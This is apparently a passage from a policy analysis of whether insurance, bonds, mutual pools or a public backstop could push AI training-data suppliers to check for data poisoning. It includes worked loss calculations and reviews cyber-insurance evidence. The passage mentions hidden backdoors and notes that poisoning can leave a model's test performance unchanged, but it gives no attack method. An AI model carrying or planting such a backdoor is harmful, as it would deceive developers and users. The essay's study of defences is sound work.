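Leung and colleagues class data poisoning as insurable, partly because they judge that losses are often independent of one another. That judgement is reasonable for an insurer whose clients each train on different data, but much less so for one that covers suppliers, because a supplier can sell the same poisoned dataset to many developers.

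Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 sales of data, each with a 1 per cent chance per year of causing a $72,500 repair. The insurer pays $725,000 in an average year. If every sale involves a different dataset and the losses are unrelated, the insurer will pay at least twice that amount only about once in 300 years.

Now suppose that the 1,000 sales consist of 50 datasets with 20 buyers each, and that a poisoned dataset affects all its buyers at once. The average cost is unchanged, but the insurer pays nothing in about 60 per cent of years. In the other 40 per cent it pays at least $1.45 million, twice the average, and in about one year in eleven it pays at least four times the average. The insurer would need to hold more money in reserve and would charge more to cover that.

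Covering many suppliers may not solve this problem either, because several of them may have collected the same doctored web pages. Leung and colleagues describe a similar risk when many firms rely on one company's AI model, and found no insurance product that covers the combined losses. A popular dataset could create the same risk for everyone who trained on it.

Insurers also have few past losses to learn from. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, attributes the new exclusions partly to this and partly to the speed at which AI can turn one mistake into thousands of claims. None of the insurers in Leung and colleagues' study has published detailed loss figures for its AI products. A companion study of 3,054 AI incidents found that cover bore little relation to what had gone wrong. Seven products covered a gradual decline in a model's performance, for which the study found no incidents,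 while only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. The eight products that cover data poisoning are therefore weak evidence that insurers have measured the risk.

Lawsuits don't fill the gap. Americans filed more than 700 over generative AI between 2020 and 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*, but the categories it highlights are patents, copyright and privacy. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that many AI cases settle out of court or take years to resolve, so the public record is incomplete.

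An insurer might take many years to learn from its own claims whether the check reduces harm. In the running example, a supplier causes harm in 3 per cent of years without the check and 1 per cent with it. By a rough calculation, an insurer would need records covering a combined total of about 770 years for suppliers with the check, and as many for those without, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. With 100 clients, half of them using the check, that would take about 15 years. If only one case in five is traced to the supplier, it would take about 78 years.

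Insurers don't always wait for such evidence. They price many new risks by judgement, and a regulator's tests with planted files could show them sooner which suppliers check well. But claims alone will be a poor guide for a long time, especially since many poisoning attacks leave a model's test performance unchanged, as *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) points out. An insurer could charge too little for years before anyone found the first backdoor.

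Some poisoning would remain uninsured at any price, because insurers exclude a client's own deliberate wrongdoing. Whether they would cover attacks by foreign states is less clear. Since March 2023 the Lloyd's market has required standalone cyber policies to exclude at least those state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. A state that poisoned one programming dataset probably wouldn't do that much damage, but some insurers' exclusions are broader, and it can take years to establish who was behind an attack. The drug company Merck fought its insurers over the NotPetya malware, which Western governments blamed on Russia, from soon after the 2017 attack until they settled in 2024.

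### Whether insurers make firms more careful

Legal scholars disagree about how well insurers police their clients. Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, argue that insurers act much like regulators. They estimate how likely harm is, decide which precautions are worthwhile, and check whether clients take them. Insurers have written safety codes, audited firms, paid for safety research and even lobbied for stricter laws. Abraham and Schwarcz (2022), in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*, reply that insurers often do little of this. They may charge too little to win customers, fail to coordinate with one another, or encourage clients to treat precautions as a formality and hide information.

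Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, accepts that both sides have real examples and asks how those examples differ. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's policing outweighs the moral hazard the cover creates. He expects this most often with catastrophes that injure outsiders, and least often with small risks and with harm from products, where customers already put pressure on the seller. Trout works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance, though he says the company did not fund the research.

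The running example gives some support to each side. Suppose the supplier buys a policy that covers harm to others, and the $40,000 check lowers the yearly probability of a $20 million loss by two percentage points. The insurer saves two per cent of whatever it would have paid, multiplied by the chance that someone traces the harm to its client:

| Policy limit | Insurer's yearly saving if every case is traced | Saving if one case in five is traced |
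|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $20,000 | $4,000 |
| $10 million | $200,000 | $40,000 |
| $20 million | $400,000 | $80,000 |

With a $1 million policy and poor tracing, the insurer has no reason to spend more than $4,000 on an inspection, or to offer a discount of more than $4,000 for a check that costs $40,000. Insurance therefore doesn't avoid the tracing problem, because an insurer never pays for harm that nobody connects to its client.

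The insurer could refuse to cover suppliers that skip the check, but competition makes that difficult. Claims on the $1 million policy average $6,000 a year without the check and $2,000 with it. A supplier can pay a little over $6,000 to an insurer that doesn't require the check, or pay a little over $2,000 to one that does and spend $40,000 on the check. It will choose the insurer that doesn't require the check, even if both have priced the risk correctly. Abraham and Schwarcz are probably right about small policies like this one.

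With a $20 million policy, the check is worth $80,000 to the insurer even when tracing is poor. An insurer with that much to lose has good reason to inspect, as Ben-Shahar and Logue would predict. This may be partly why AIUC combines its $50 million limit with an audit. But few small suppliers could afford such a policy.

### What happened with cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest thing to a trial of insuring data suppliers, because a firm's computer security is also hard for an outsider to judge. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) examined policies that insurers had filed with American state regulators. Some insurers charged a flat rate, so a client saved nothing on its premium by improving its security. Others set the price mainly by the client's size and industry. Only the more sophisticated insurers adjusted it for the client's security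 practices.

Talesh (2018) found that insurers were more active outside pricing. They offered clients advice, lawyers and help after a breach, and he calls them "compliance managers". This lends some support to Ben-Shahar and Logue, but helping a firm follow the law after a breach is different from preventing one. In 2021, researchers at RUSI, a British security think tank, concluded that cyber insurance had improved security less than policymakers had hoped. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) draw a similar lesson from cybersecurity and doubt that liability and insurance will make AI much safer.

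The best evidence that insurers can police a risk came after ransomware losses rose sharply around 2020, when many insurers began to refuse clients that did not use multifactor authentication, a simple and well-understood safeguard. Insurers can evidently impose a known precaution when losses are large and obvious. But a firm hit by ransomware knows at once and files a claim within weeks, whereas a backdoor may stay hidden for years.

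These studies didn't compare attacks on otherwise similar insured and uninsured firms, so they can't show how many breaches insurance prevented or caused. The Michigan tank study is much stronger evidence that pricing can work, but it covers a risk that is far easier to assess.

Insurers have not yet settled on equivalent questions for AI. Panos Leledakis, who runs a training academy for financial advisers, told the privacy association IAPP that some insurers were starting to ask about access controls, staff training and rules on the use of AI, but he could not confirm that such governance was a standard test for cover (Andrews, *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*). Relm's checklist for AI vendors includes model testing, monitoring and human oversight, but not checks for poisoned training data.

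### Requiring cover that few insurers sell

If from next year a government required every registered supplier to carry a $1 million policy against poisoning, insurers might turn most small suppliers away or set a minimum premium to pay for assessing them. A $25,000 minimum would take 1.25 per cent of revenue from a supplier with $2 million in sales, but 12.5 per cent from one with $200,000.

For now, insurers would more likely refuse the suppliers they know least about than the worst ones. That weakens one reply that supporters of the duty could make, which is that some suppliers ought to leave the trade, as some Texas oil operators did.

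Insurers might instead sell token policies that satisfy the law but hardly ever pay, because they have high deductibles, broad AI exclusions and short periods for claims. These could be worth accepting at first, since even poor policies would give insurers some experience of the trade, and a regulator could demand better cover later. But buyers might trust a nearly worthless certificate, and suppliers would pay for it without having to check anything. For the largest AI developers, Trout prefers narrow, compulsory cover against catastrophes to a broad, shallow mandate. This cover would come from a specialised insurer, ideally one that the developers own together.

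Data suppliers could also form a mutual insurer. The members would know the trade and could set standards for one another. Leung and colleagues think such pools are plausible for firms with similar risks, because the members can bear routine losses themselves and buy outside insurance against larger ones. But labelling firms and web-data brokers have rather different risks, and a small pool would be fragile. If 100 suppliers each paid in $20,000 a year, one dataset that cost its buyers $1.45 million to repair would use up nearly three-quarters of a year's income. The mutual would therefore depend heavily on outside insurance and might have trouble getting it.

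A public backstop would provide that protection by having the government pay losses above a set amount, as the United States agreed to share terrorism losses when insurers withdrew cover after the September 2001 attacks. The best argument for a backstop is that private insurers might cover ordinary losses if they knew that a single widely used dataset, or an attack by a foreign state, could not bankrupt them. The drawback is that taxpayers would bear the worst losses, and insurers and suppliers would have less reason to prevent them. Leung and colleagues compare six arrangements for losses that hit many firms at once, and rate this one the most prone to moral hazard. They also expect it to be introduced last, because no disaster has yet forced governments to act.

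Compulsory insurance for data suppliers therefore seems premature. A modest bond against missed checks doesn't need an insurer to predict how often backdoors cause harm, and the supplier can post it in cash if no surety will back it. In the meantime, developers can buy the poisoning cover that exists, and the regulator can collect their insurers' claims records in confidence.

The regulator could also test the market before passing a law. It could describe three invented suppliers, one careful, one careless and one too new to have a record, and ask several insurers to quote for each using the same policy wording. If most refused all three, a duty to insure would close businesses regardless of how well they checked their data. If the insurers quoted the careful and careless suppliers the same price, insurance might compensate some buyers, but it would give suppliers no reason to check their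 data.
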